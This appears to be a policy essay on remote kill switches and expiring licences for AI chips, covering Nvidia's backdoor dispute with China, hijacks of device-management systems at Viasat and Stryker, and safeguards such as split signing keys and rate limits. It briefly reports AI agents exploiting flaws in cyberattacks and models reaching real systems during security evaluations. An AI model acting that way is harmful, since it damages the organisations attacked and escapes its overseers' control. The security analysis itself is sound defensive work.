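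Reuters noted that blocking AI chips from starting up would be harder to build than location checks. On 15 May 2025, Foster and seven other House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for location verification, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Foster still supported blocking start-up, and he backed time-limited licences in a talk published later that month, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*.

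China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking and remotely disabling its chips. The regulator also mentioned the American lawmakers' call for tracking. Nvidia denied having any such backdoor.

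The regulator published no evidence that the H20 contained a kill switch. Its claim also goes well beyond the technical papers, according to which Nvidia's chips contain useful components but someone would still have to build the disabling function. The worry had some basis, though, since Foster, an American congressman, had just publicly proposed such a function. His proposal gave Beijing an argument against American chips even though no one had yet built the function into one.

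The timing was bad for Nvidia because the Trump administration had lifted a ban on H20 sales to China about two weeks earlier, and the company expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips. On 5 August Nvidia published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* names the author as David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer.

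Nvidia's position in China remained unsettled after its denial. The United States later agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 and eased its licensing policy in January 2026. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

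On 17 November Nvidia told investors that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had also left such sales out of its forecast. The company did not say why it had stopped or whether it would resume.

AsiaOne attributes Beijing's restrictions to its wish to depend less on American technology, not to fear of a kill switch. These motives are hard to separate, because a government that feared remote shutdown would have good reason to want its own chips. But it would also want them in order to build up Chinese chipmakers or protect itself against another American export ban. An accusation about backdoors would help with either aim, whether or not Chinese officials believed it.

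### Nvidia's use of Clipper

Nvidia's reply was evidently meant for Washington as well as Beijing. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* read it this way, and the reply's long passage about the Clipper chip makes little sense otherwise. Nvidia argues that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and cites Clipper as proof. It writes that researchers found flaws in Clipper that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software, and that the system created central weaknesses that adversaries could exploit.

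Clipper is good evidence that a government's control over a device may fail, but weak evidence that an enemy will seize that control. The flaw that Blaze found allowed a bypass, as CPO Magazine also notes. The comparable failure in an AI chip would be a smuggler getting round the licence check.

Nvidia's point about central weaknesses is more reasonable, although nobody is known to have stolen Clipper's escrowed keys. Nvidia could have supported it better with Frankel and Yung's warning that a proposed repair would let outsiders lock Clipper devices, or with the Athens case, in which attackers actually hijacked a wiretap system.

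CNAS, which supports on-chip controls, also criticises Clipper. It contrasts Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that helps deter iPhone theft without giving the government access. The two sides agree that Clipper was a bad design but disagree about whether a chip licence resembles it. A licence differs from Clipper in one respect. Nvidia objects to "secret" backdoors, but the owner of a licensed chip would know about the lock and have to apply for each renewal. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open to inspection.

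Nvidia's other main argument is about control. It accepts features like "find my phone" and remote wiping because they are optional software that the user controls, but it calls a hardware kill switch a permanent flaw, like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. That comparison fits a stop command well. An expiring licence is more like a car that needs a new code from the dealer every week. This may be worse for an honest driver, who is stranded if the dealer loses the codes.

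The distinction between optional and compulsory controls is sound, but a smuggler would turn optional ones off. The line between software and hardware is also less clear than Nvidia suggests, since Petrie's 2024 licence would arrive as a firmware update and still be compulsory. Nvidia has been willing to limit what customers do with hardware they own. In 2021 it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips, though not with a remote kill switch.

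Nvidia also lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the things that run on its chips. As an argument against a kill switch, this list overstates the danger of the main proposals, because CNAS wants the controls primarily on specialised data-centre chips. But some hospitals and public services rely on data centres, so they would still face some risk.

The company had billions of dollars in Chinese sales to protect and disliked a bill in Congress, so it had strong reasons to reject kill switches whether or not they were secure. It would also have a commercial reason to avoid them if they were insecure, because a single successful attack on a shutdown function could drive away customers everywhere.

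## How far the wiretap cases apply to AI chips

Nobody in the wiretap cases is known to have used police access to switch anything off, although Nvidia cited Clipper as a warning about kill switches. The Athens intruders copied calls, and the Salt Typhoon hackers took records and messages. Attacks on systems that let a company disable devices remotely provide better evidence about shutdown.

### Cars, modems and laptops

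Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, fitted the cars it sold with devices that could stop them from starting. It used these to repossess cars from buyers who fell behind on payments, and it could sound the horn if its agents thought an owner was hiding a car. In early 2010 more than 100 customers found that their cars wouldn't start or their horns wouldn't stop. Police charged a 20-year-old man the dealership had recently fired (Carlton 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*).

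The dealership had closed the man's account, but he allegedly logged in with a former colleague's password. *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a *Wired* report that the man first searched for particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 cars with the device and began working through it alphabetically. Staff at first assumed that the cars had mechanical faults, although somebody had been altering the dealership's records since mid-February and had entered the dead rapper Tupac Shakur as a buyer. The trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010).

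The attack on the satellite company Viasat was much larger. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, intruders disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network, including most of those then active in Ukraine. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruders got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, reached the part of the network from which engineers ran the service, and sent the modems "legitimate, targeted management commands". The commands overwrote data the modems needed to connect, and large numbers across Europe dropped off the network within about 45 minutes.

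Viasat stabilised the network within several days, but many customers took longer to get back online. A factory reset could restore a modem, but the company often found it quicker to send a new one. By 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements and was still supplying more. In Germany, the attack cut off remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

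In March 2026, news reports described a similar attack on Stryker, a large American medical technology company. The attackers had reportedly taken over Microsoft Intune, a tool companies use to manage employees' laptops and phones, and used its wipe function to erase the devices. The central claim is well supported, because a week later CISA (2026) cited the attack in an alert about the misuse of legitimate device-management software. Stryker and Microsoft contributed to the alert, which advised companies to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping.

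The details are less certain. SOCRadar, a security company, repeats reports that the attackers compromised an administrator's account and created another with full powers, but notes that Stryker has not confirmed this. Stryker initially said it had found no malware, but its *Customer Updates* (2026) later reported that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. A group called Handala claimed the attack on a website that the Justice Department attributes to Iran's intelligence ministry.

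Estimates of how many devices the attack wiped differ a lot. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, told investors that it wiped 40,000 laptops, according to Healthcare Dive. A source told the news site BleepingComputer that it wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours, which is compatible with Lobo's figure if the rest were phones and other machines. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* gives more than 200,000, without a source. Stryker needed until the first week of April to restore its ordering, shipping and manufacturing.

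In each case the attackers got into the system that controlled the devices and sent commands the devices were built to obey, so they didn't have to attack 100 cars or 40,000 laptops one at a time. These attacks support Nvidia's warning about hijacks much better than Clipper does. But they don't show how likely a hijack is, because companies manage an enormous number of phones and laptops this way and most are never hijacked.

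### Quiet theft and noisy sabotage

A spy who wants years of access would rather have a wiretap than a shutdown function. A wiretap is most useful to an intruder when nobody notices it. The Athens taps ran for about seven months, and the abuse at Telecom Italia lasted ten years. A shutdown is hard to miss, so an attacker can probably use the function only once or twice before the operator locks them out. Viasat's staff were already responding to a flood of malicious traffic when they saw the modems disappear.

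But only the shutdown itself is easy to notice. An intruder can break in undetected and wait until a shutdown would do the most damage. Viasat's modems failed on the morning of an invasion, which was probably not a coincidence. Victims may also misread what they see, as the Austin dealership did. If an intruder slowed a data centre's chips by 10 per cent instead of stopping them, the engineers might spend weeks looking for a fault in their own software.

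It is easier to recover from a shutdown than from a leak. Viasat could replace its modems, but the FBI can't take back what a foreign intelligence service learned about whom the FBI was watching. For AI chips, this holds only if the chips can be restarted. An attacker who exploited the numbering flaw in Petrie's 2024 licence design could make a chip reject every later licence, and the owner might then have to replace the chip.

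### One signing key and many wiretap consoles

The best reason to fear a hijacked shutdown more than a hijacked wiretap is that control over AI chips would be more concentrated. Each American carrier runs its own wiretap system, so the Salt Typhoon hackers had to break into at least nine companies. The Athens intruders could tap only Vodafone's customers. But a single company designs a large share of the world's AI chips, and a stop command signed with its key could in principle reach millions of devices belonging to unrelated hospitals, banks and laboratories.

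Supporters of chip controls reasonably reply that an expiring licence exposes much less to the network than a wiretap console does. A carrier's console has to accept new targets from people who log in, whereas a licensed chip doesn't need a network connection and has no log-in to steal or stop command to forge. A stolen signing key would generally only let chips run for longer.

If an intruder blocked the renewal of licences like Petrie's, the chips might take almost six days to stop, and owners would complain about the missing renewals before many chips had stopped. By comparison, Viasat had about two hours between the first malicious traffic and the loss of most of the modems.

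This reply works better for the chip than for the office that issues the licences. The attackers in Austin and at Viasat and Stryker all targeted the systems that controlled the devices. A licensing office could be attacked the same way because it would need staff, a service that thousands of owners could reach, and a database of stolen or suspect chips. An intruder who marked 100,000 legitimately owned chips as stolen would cause the office's own computers to refuse to renew their licences, without touching the signing key. Licensing would slow such an attack and give people time to correct it, but the attack could still affect every chip on the list.

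The wiretap comparison is weakest for location checks that can't stop a chip. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for it, points out that timing a chip's reply would not reveal what the chip was computing or change how it ran. But the group goes too far when it says the bill forbids kill switches, because the bill just doesn't require them.

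### What a shutdown function adds to firmware updates

Someone who stole Nvidia's signing key could already write firmware that stops a chip from working, so perhaps a shutdown function would add little to a risk that everybody accepts. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a similar argument about location checks, which it says would use the secure channels through which Nvidia's chips already prove their configuration. It adds that chip operators already collect more revealing data, such as each chip's power consumption.

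The argument is sound for location checks. It is less convincing for shutdown, because a permanent stop command would save the attacker a lot of work. An attacker who has stolen only the firmware key has to write malicious firmware that runs on the right model, then get owners to install it. Data-centre operators can choose when to update, and they can try new firmware on a few machines first. A stop command would already be on the chip and tested by the manufacturer, much as Ericsson's wiretap function was already in Vodafone's exchanges.

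Viasat's experience supports this. The company had a normal process for updating its modems' firmware but found no evidence that the attackers had used it. They sent management commands instead, presumably because that was easier.

A shutdown function would also put more people in a position to misuse it. A maker might sign firmware for a given chip a few times a year and keep the key offline in between. But a million chips with six-day licences would need about 60 million licences a year, so the signing system would have to run almost continuously. Regulators and their contractors would have some control over it, and so might officials from several governments. Ozzie's critics made the same objection to his plan for unlocking phones, and the Austin case shows that an outsider may need very little to misuse a system when many people hold passwords to it.

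The last addition is a legal duty to keep the function working. If a maker finds a dangerous flaw in an optional feature, it can remove the feature, and a cautious owner can disable it. Neither could lawfully do so if the government required the feature. American carriers have been in this position since 1994. They can repair their wiretap software, but they can't lawfully remove it, even if they think they would be safer without it.

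Still, the argument from existing risk is partly right even for shutdown. Intruders disabled Viasat's and Stryker's equipment with ordinary management tools, though no law had required either company to install a kill switch. Data centres have such tools too, so an attacker who wants to stop one company's chips may find it simplest to break into that company. A compulsory shutdown system would mainly add the ability to stop the chips of many unrelated companies at once.

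### The cost of a false shutdown

A false shutdown of a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would waste about $2 million for each day the chips sat idle. This assumes that the chips last five years and cost about $37,500 each, the price implied by the reported shipments to Russia, or $3.75 billion in total.

The people who depend on the chips could lose much more. One analyst estimated that Stryker's sales for the quarter were about $317 million below analysts' expectations, though the company's executives expected to make up the loss over the rest of the year. Some patients' operations were rescheduled because personalised implants were late.

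Stryker's medical products were unaffected, but federal prosecutors wrote that the attack "in some cases interfered with the delivery of emergency medical care" in Maryland, according to The Record. Some hospitals disconnected from Stryker for fear that the attack would spread, and clinicians had to rely on radio and verbal descriptions.

Nvidia's warning about hospitals is stronger than its list of scanners suggests, because a data-centre shutdown could also affect hospitals indirectly. The attack on Stryker, a hospital supplier, affected hospitals through the company's office computers.

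### The cost of a false permission

A false permission lets a chip run when it shouldn't. It can result from a bypass, such as a smuggler's forged licence, or from a hijack in which an intruder makes the licensing office approve the wrong chips. Either way, the failure might go unnoticed for a long time, as a hijacked wiretap can, because a chip running on a forged licence behaves like any other.

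The harm from a false permission depends on the purpose of the lock. If smugglers unlock 10,000 of their 450,000 chips, the lock has still stopped the great majority. But a single developer could defeat a pause on dangerous AI development. If everyone else stops and one laboratory has forged licences for enough chips, the pause may do little except remove its competitors. The laboratory might even save its forgeries until governments ordered the pause, when they would be most valuable and nobody would yet have had a reason to look for them.

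Trusting a lock can increase the harm if it fails. CNAS hopes that locks would open new export markets, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects the same of location checks. If the government relaxed its export rules because it trusted the lock, and smugglers then found a bypass, China could end up with more American chips than if nobody had built the lock.

Smugglers would have a reason to attack the lock every day, since each chip they unlock is worth tens of thousands of dollars. A foreign government would probably want to shut down another country's data centres only in a war or a serious crisis. Attempts to bypass the lock are therefore close to certain, while a large false shutdown is less likely but could do far more harm in a day. For export control, a false shutdown seems the more serious objection, because a lock that fails on some chips is still useful. For a pause, a false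 permission is at least as serious.

### Attackers with AI tools

Warnings in late 2026 suggest that more people can now attempt attacks like these. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers connect a cheap AI model to software designed for testing a company's defences, then let the model probe everything the target has exposed to the internet. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the operator gave only rudimentary instructions and the AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

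The FBI then warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been under way since at least October. Their targets included government and law enforcement (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some on federal agencies. A chip licensing office would probably be part of a government or work closely with one, so it would be the kind of organization these attackers already target.

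The NCSC's November assessment was partly reassuring, because the agency had seen no new kinds of weakness and thought good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks. Fast automated attacks also produce a lot of activity that defenders can detect. The agency thought AI mainly leaves less room for error at organisations that neglect basic security (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

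However, most of the intruders in these cases got in through basic security failures. The Salt Typhoon hackers exploited default passwords, Viasat had misconfigured its VPN, and the Austin intrusion took only a borrowed password. AI systems are good at finding such mistakes. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. So AI tools probably raise the odds of a hijack through a badly run office more than the odds of a bypass that requires taking a chip apart in a laboratory.

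They may also help smugglers find flaws in the firmware that checks a licence. Software makers have been issuing patches at record rates since June, which suggests that defenders are finding more flaws too. But a patch protects only the devices whose owners install it, and a smuggler who has found a way around the licence check has good reason not to install one.

The NCSC's reassurance may become outdated while the chips are still in use. On 1 December the agency reported that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, and called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Success in a test doesn't prove the models could break into a well-defended licensing office. But a programme begun in 2027 might not cover most chips until the 2030s,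 and it would have to withstand the attackers of that time.

It is also uncertain how secure the signatures themselves are. The NSA said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC confirmed the next day that a new discovery was valid but declined to name the algorithms. If the affected algorithms include those that chips use to check signatures, an attacker might be able to forge licences or firmware without stealing any key. No official has said that they do. Chips like those in Petrie's 2025 design would be worst affected, because the regulator's public key is built permanently into the circuit and a firmware update couldn't replace it.

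## Safeguards and what each would have stopped

An intruder in Austin disabled more than 100 cars with one borrowed password. Requiring a second person to approve each command would have made this harder. The equivalent for AI chips is to have each chip act on a message only if several independent organisations have signed it.

### Splitting the signing authority

Suppose five organisations each hold a private key, and every chip contains the five matching public keys. The chip accepts a licence or a stop command only if it carries at least three valid signatures, so a thief with one or two of the keys can't forge either. Clipper also split a secret between two escrow agencies, but the police had to combine both halves in one machine to use it. Separate signatures avoid this weak point because the keys never have to be in the same place.

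To see how much a split might help, assume that each holder has a 5 per cent chance of losing its key to an intruder. This figure and the others below are only illustrative, since nobody has good data on such thefts. If the thefts are independent, the chance that an intruder gets at least three of the five keys is:

10(0.05)³(0.95) ² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.00116

The three terms are the chances of losing exactly three, four and five keys. They add up to about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single holder.

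But the five holders may all use the same signing software. If there is also a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes every key at once, the risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00116, or about 2.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. Using nine holders and requiring five signatures would reduce the risk only to 2.0 per cent, whereas halving the chance of a shared flaw would reduce it to 1.1 per cent. Shared software and vendors therefore matter more than the number of holders. Hackers breached the FBI's network in 2026 through a vendor's infrastructure, and five agencies that relied on one vendor could all be breached the same way.

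Automation is another shared weakness. If licences last only days, the holders' computers would have to sign almost continuously, without human review. An intruder who added a false entry to a list that all five computers trusted would get all five signatures.

A split also protects against different things depending on the lock. With a stop command, an intruder needs three keys to shut down a chip. With an expiring licence, he needs three keys to forge permission, but he can cause a shutdown by knocking three holders offline, because the remaining two can't renew anything. If he has a 5 per cent chance of knocking out each holder, the risks are:

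| Signatures needed for a licence | Chance that a thief can forge licences | Chance that an attacker can block renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that, under a treaty between major powers, a licence from any one of several states could be enough to keep a chip running, so all of them would have to agree to disable it. This is a good defence against a government that abuses the off switch, but it would work badly for export controls, because one stolen key or one friendly government could unlock every smuggled chip.

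Their basic scheme requires every approving state to sign any change to the chips' rules. They warn that a state that had secretly found a way to break the locks could use this veto to block the repair.

Splitting the regulator's key achieves little if the chip's maker can still replace the firmware alone. Petrie suggested in 2024 that two-thirds of approved regulators might have to sign each licence. In his design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, and he warned that a thief with the maker's firmware key, or a corrupt employee, could make altered firmware look genuine. The Athens intruders similarly rewrote the exchange's software instead of getting anyone's approval, so a second signature would not have stopped them.

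Nobody has built split signing for an AI chip lock, but companies can already require a second administrator's approval in device-management software, as CISA advised after the Stryker attack. That might have stopped the attackers. However, they reportedly used one administrator's account to create another, and the safeguard fails if an attacker can create the second approver this way.

### Logs that the operator cannot rewrite

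The Athens intruders switched off the exchange's transaction log, and the Salt Typhoon hackers deleted logs on routers. A log is harder to falsify if a separate organisation keeps it and cannot issue commands.

For AI chips, the signing office could send this log-keeper a copy of every licence, refusal and stop command. Owners would report the commands their chips received. If the office had recorded 1,000 stop commands and owners reported 1,400, somebody would have issued 400 outside the proper system. Vodafone couldn't make this kind of comparison for wiretaps because it lacked the program for managing them.

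A log of commands doesn't prevent the first false shutdown, but it could shorten the attack. The Austin dealership's staff might have stopped looking for mechanical faults much sooner if someone had shown them one. The log is less useful against forged permission, because a smuggler won't report his own forgeries. Petrie suggests that the security blocks on a chip could sign a record of the work they had allowed, but leaves this to future research.

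A stricter version would make the chip reject any message without the log-keeper's signature, so a thief with the office's key would have to leave a trace. But the log-keeper could then stop licensed chips by going offline.

Nvidia has built part of such a system. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's location software, Fleet Intelligence, produces records that feed BIS audits. Nvidia is also appointing a chief compliance officer who will report to Jensen Huang and the board. But Nvidia signs its chips' firmware, so it is not an independent record-keeper. Avellar discusses using outside auditors accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet. BIS would struggle to do all the checking itself. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, and Avellar thinks even that would not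 be enough.

### Leaving the function out

Vodafone's exchanges contained wiretap software that the company didn't manage. Leaving it out would have made the intruders' work harder, though perhaps not impossible.

The function has to be left out entirely, because intruders can turn on one that is merely disabled. Vodafone had never paid for the key that activated Ericsson's wiretap system, but the intruders bypassed the need for a key. For a chip, this means writing firmware without shutdown code or manufacturing the chip without a shutdown circuit.

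Smugglers would decline a lock if they could, so a government can't let each buyer choose whether to have one. It can, however, leave the lock off whole classes of chips. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only on specialised AI chips and keep it off personal devices. Huizenga's amendment would not apply its requirements to chips inside the United States, or require mechanisms for chips that are neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres.

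Such exemptions could still leave a dormant function in an American hospital's data centre, because a manufacturer may find it cheaper to make one version for everybody, as the makers of telephone switches did. Separate firmware for exported chips would avoid this, but the manufacturer would have to maintain and test two versions. Fleet Intelligence is closer to the safer arrangement because it is a separate tool, though Nvidia will require foreign neoclouds to use it.

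### Letting outsiders test the design

The NSA kept Clipper's cipher secret, and Blaze did not discover that he could forge LEAFs until he got hold of prototypes. By then NIST had adopted the standard. Clipper's designers knew that the checksum was short, so outside testing might not have taught them much, but everyone else would have learned about the weakness.

Public documentation might also have exposed Juniper's replaced constant. If Juniper had published a method for calculating its original constant, anyone could have repeated the calculation and noticed that the firewalls contained a different number. For much the same reason, Aarne and Petrie want designers to justify every choice in a chip lock. They think commercial chipmakers are too rushed to do this well, and that buyers can't easily judge the result. Their suggested models are open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra,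 which design security components for chips.

Someone could alter a chip at the factory even if its design is sound. Aarne and Petrie would therefore test about one finished device in 1,000 extensively, including by imaging its circuits. If a saboteur slips in n altered devices and inspectors sample a fraction p of all devices, the chance of catching at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At that sampling rate, the chance is 63 per cent with 1,000 altered devices but only about 10 per cent with 100, so a saboteur who wanted to shut down one small data centre would probably escape detection. Aarne and Petrie would also give outside researchers randomly chosen devices to attack.

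Openness helps attackers too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw in chips they have already made. If researchers publish a flaw after the chips ship, smugglers could use it to bypass the lock permanently. That is a reason to test before production, even if it delays a chip by months. Petrie wanted testers with no connection to the chipmakers, who might care more about keeping costs and disruption down.

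### Limits on what a command can do

Viasat lost tens of thousands of modems in about 45 minutes, and Stryker's attackers reportedly wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. A working limit of 100 devices an hour would have cut these totals to about 75 modems at Viasat and 300 devices at Stryker.

A single chip can't enforce the limit, because it can't detect how many others have received a stop command. The signing office could instead keep its key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without revealing the key, and set the module to refuse to sign more than a fixed number of commands an hour. This would restrict an intruder who has taken over the office's computers, provided he can't change the limit, but not a thief who has extracted the key.

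A chip can enforce some other limits even if the key is stolen. It can accept only commands that name that specific chip, and it can restart 24 hours after a shutdown unless it receives another valid order. Petrie also recommends using different signing keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were split into 20 equal batches, stealing one key would affect 50,000 chips.

If chips run on licences that expire, an intruder in the licensing office could shut chips down by refusing renewals. The office could let one employee refuse renewals for up to 50 chips a day and require more people to approve any beyond that. An intruder who marked 100,000 chips as stolen to block their renewals would then reach the limit almost at once.

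The limit would also slow a shutdown in a real emergency. At 1,000 chips a day, stopping a million would take nearly three years. That rate is tolerable for catching smugglers but useless for a sudden pause in AI development. Governments could keep an override for such a pause, but attackers would then target it.

Nobody has built these limits into a chip shutdown system, but a product for AI agents suggests how a command's scope could be restricted. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, session or agent, or a company's entire account in an emergency. It blocks the agents' credentials and doesn't act on the chips.

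### Notice and an appeal before shutdown

The Austin drivers learned of the commands when their cars wouldn't start. A chip regulator could instead warn an owner, explain its reasons, and keep renewing the licences for 14 days while someone outside the licensing office heard an appeal. If a tampered router had caused an honest company in Johor to fail its location checks, the company could use that time to invite an inspector.

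The warning should come from outside the office as well, perhaps from the log-keeper. An intruder who controlled the office's computers could otherwise cancel the warnings along with the licences.

A smuggler would get an extra 14 days of computing, which seems minor because it is less than 1 per cent of a chip's life if the chip lasts five years. The extra time would matter much more if the regulator wanted to stop a dangerous training run, because the developer might need only two weeks to finish it.

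Huizenga's amendment allows time to fix a failed location check but doesn't provide for an appeal. An appeal matters less when a failed check doesn't stop the chip. Avellar recommends investigating suspicious results and acting only if the investigation confirms a violation. A region lock that shut down chips automatically would skip the investigation.

### Tracking systems that store less

The hackers who reached surveillance data at Google, and apparently at the carriers, could steal only what those companies had kept. Keeping less data would have made some of the thefts less valuable, though it would not have shut the hackers out. It would have made no difference to the Athens taps, which copied live calls.

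The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that a ping-based system would only confirm a chip's approximate region. That is a fair description of the ping, but Huizenga's amendment would also allow the government to store a record of each chip's location and user. The system could store less by keeping only the chip's identity number, the date and whether it passed the check, and deleting the timing data. Anyone who stole these records could still learn which chips were under suspicion, but not where they were.

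Investigators would also lose evidence if nobody kept the earlier measurements. For example, a delay that gradually increased over several months might reveal that a company had moved its chips.

Chips that reliably enforced their own rules would in principle need little tracking, but Aarne and Petrie concluded that some would probably remain necessary, because inspectors would still have to look for tampering. Nvidia's existing system stores more than the minimum, since it lets customers prove each chip's identity and location to auditors.

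### Fail-closed or fail-open

An attacker can shut down a fail-closed chip by blocking its renewals. A fail-open chip doesn't have this problem, but its owner can escape a stop command by unplugging the network cable. Designers can usually reduce one danger only by increasing the other.

Petrie chose a fail-closed design, in which a chip stops working unless its licence is renewed, because a smuggler could easily escape a stop command. Longer licences protect owners against blocked renewals but give smugglers more time. If a licence lasts 30 days, an attacker has to block every delivery route for up to a month to shut the chip down, but a smuggler can keep using the chip for up to a month after the regulator cuts him off.

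A weakness of Petrie's 2025 design is that each security block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the chip needs a new licence before it can work again. An attacker who blocked renewals could therefore disable the chips by cutting the data centre's electricity, rather than waiting days for the licences to expire. An ordinary power cut during a network failure would have the same effect. His 2024 version also loses the unused part of a licence when the power goes off, but the chip can keep spare licences in its memory. Preserving the allowance itself would require memory that the owner couldn't reset.

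A chip could also fall back to limited use instead of stopping. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any small group of chips with slow enough network links run any workload. They would set the group size to match the computing power that malicious users could get elsewhere. This would keep many small businesses running during an attack, but a large data centre might still lose most of its capacity.

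A fail-open design makes more sense for a cloud company that wants an emergency stop for its own machines, since the company would not want a healthy data centre to shut down because a licensing office had gone offline.

### What the designers say about hijacks

CNAS wrote in 2024 that controls on chips do not require secret monitoring or insecure back doors. Later proposals are more specific. In a 2025 paper, Petrie aims to stop anyone from using the security blocks to shut out legitimate users, steal data or alter calculations. Petrie and Aarne require that chips accept new rules only if enough of the designated parties approve, and that outsiders be able to check for back doors. They also want false alarms to be rare, because a tamper alarm may permanently disable a chip.

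They roughly estimate that developers would ordinarily accept an extra 1 to 2 per cent in costs, rising to 5 per cent to satisfy regulations and 20 per cent with high-level political support. They also want the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, which conflicts with the time this kind of security takes. They estimate that chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unprotected ones in leading AI development. Firmware would be quicker, but harder for auditors to check on a manufacturer's proprietary chip.

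Petrie's 2025 paper covers ways to bypass chip licensing much more thoroughly than ways to hijack it. Of the ten attacks it lists, seven would mainly help someone run a chip without permission. Two, destroying the signing keys and cutting off communications, would stop legitimate chips. Sabotage during design or manufacture could do either. Petrie leaves out how a regulator would decide which chips to license, so he doesn't consider an intruder who corrupts those decisions. This is a serious gap, because the attackers in Austin and at Viasat and Stryker all worked through the systems that managed the devices.

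Aarne and Petrie come closer to the problem when they discuss rival countries. They suggest giving each chip two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their results differ. Neither bloc could then secretly permit forbidden work, but either could presumably stop the chip by making its own processor return a wrong result. They do warn that a bloc designing the licensing mechanism for another bloc's chips might hide a flaw in it to restrict those chips.

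Outside assessments have also concentrated on bypasses. The CSET study that Jacob Feldgoise discussed with Tavenner compared how well types of location check would catch smugglers, but did not include an attempt to break into a working system. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) warns that someone with physical access might extract a chip's key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. It proposes identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the hardware security problems facing on-chip verification "severe" and "unsolved". No outside team appears to have published an attempt to hijack a chip licensing system, and nobody has yet built a complete one to attack.
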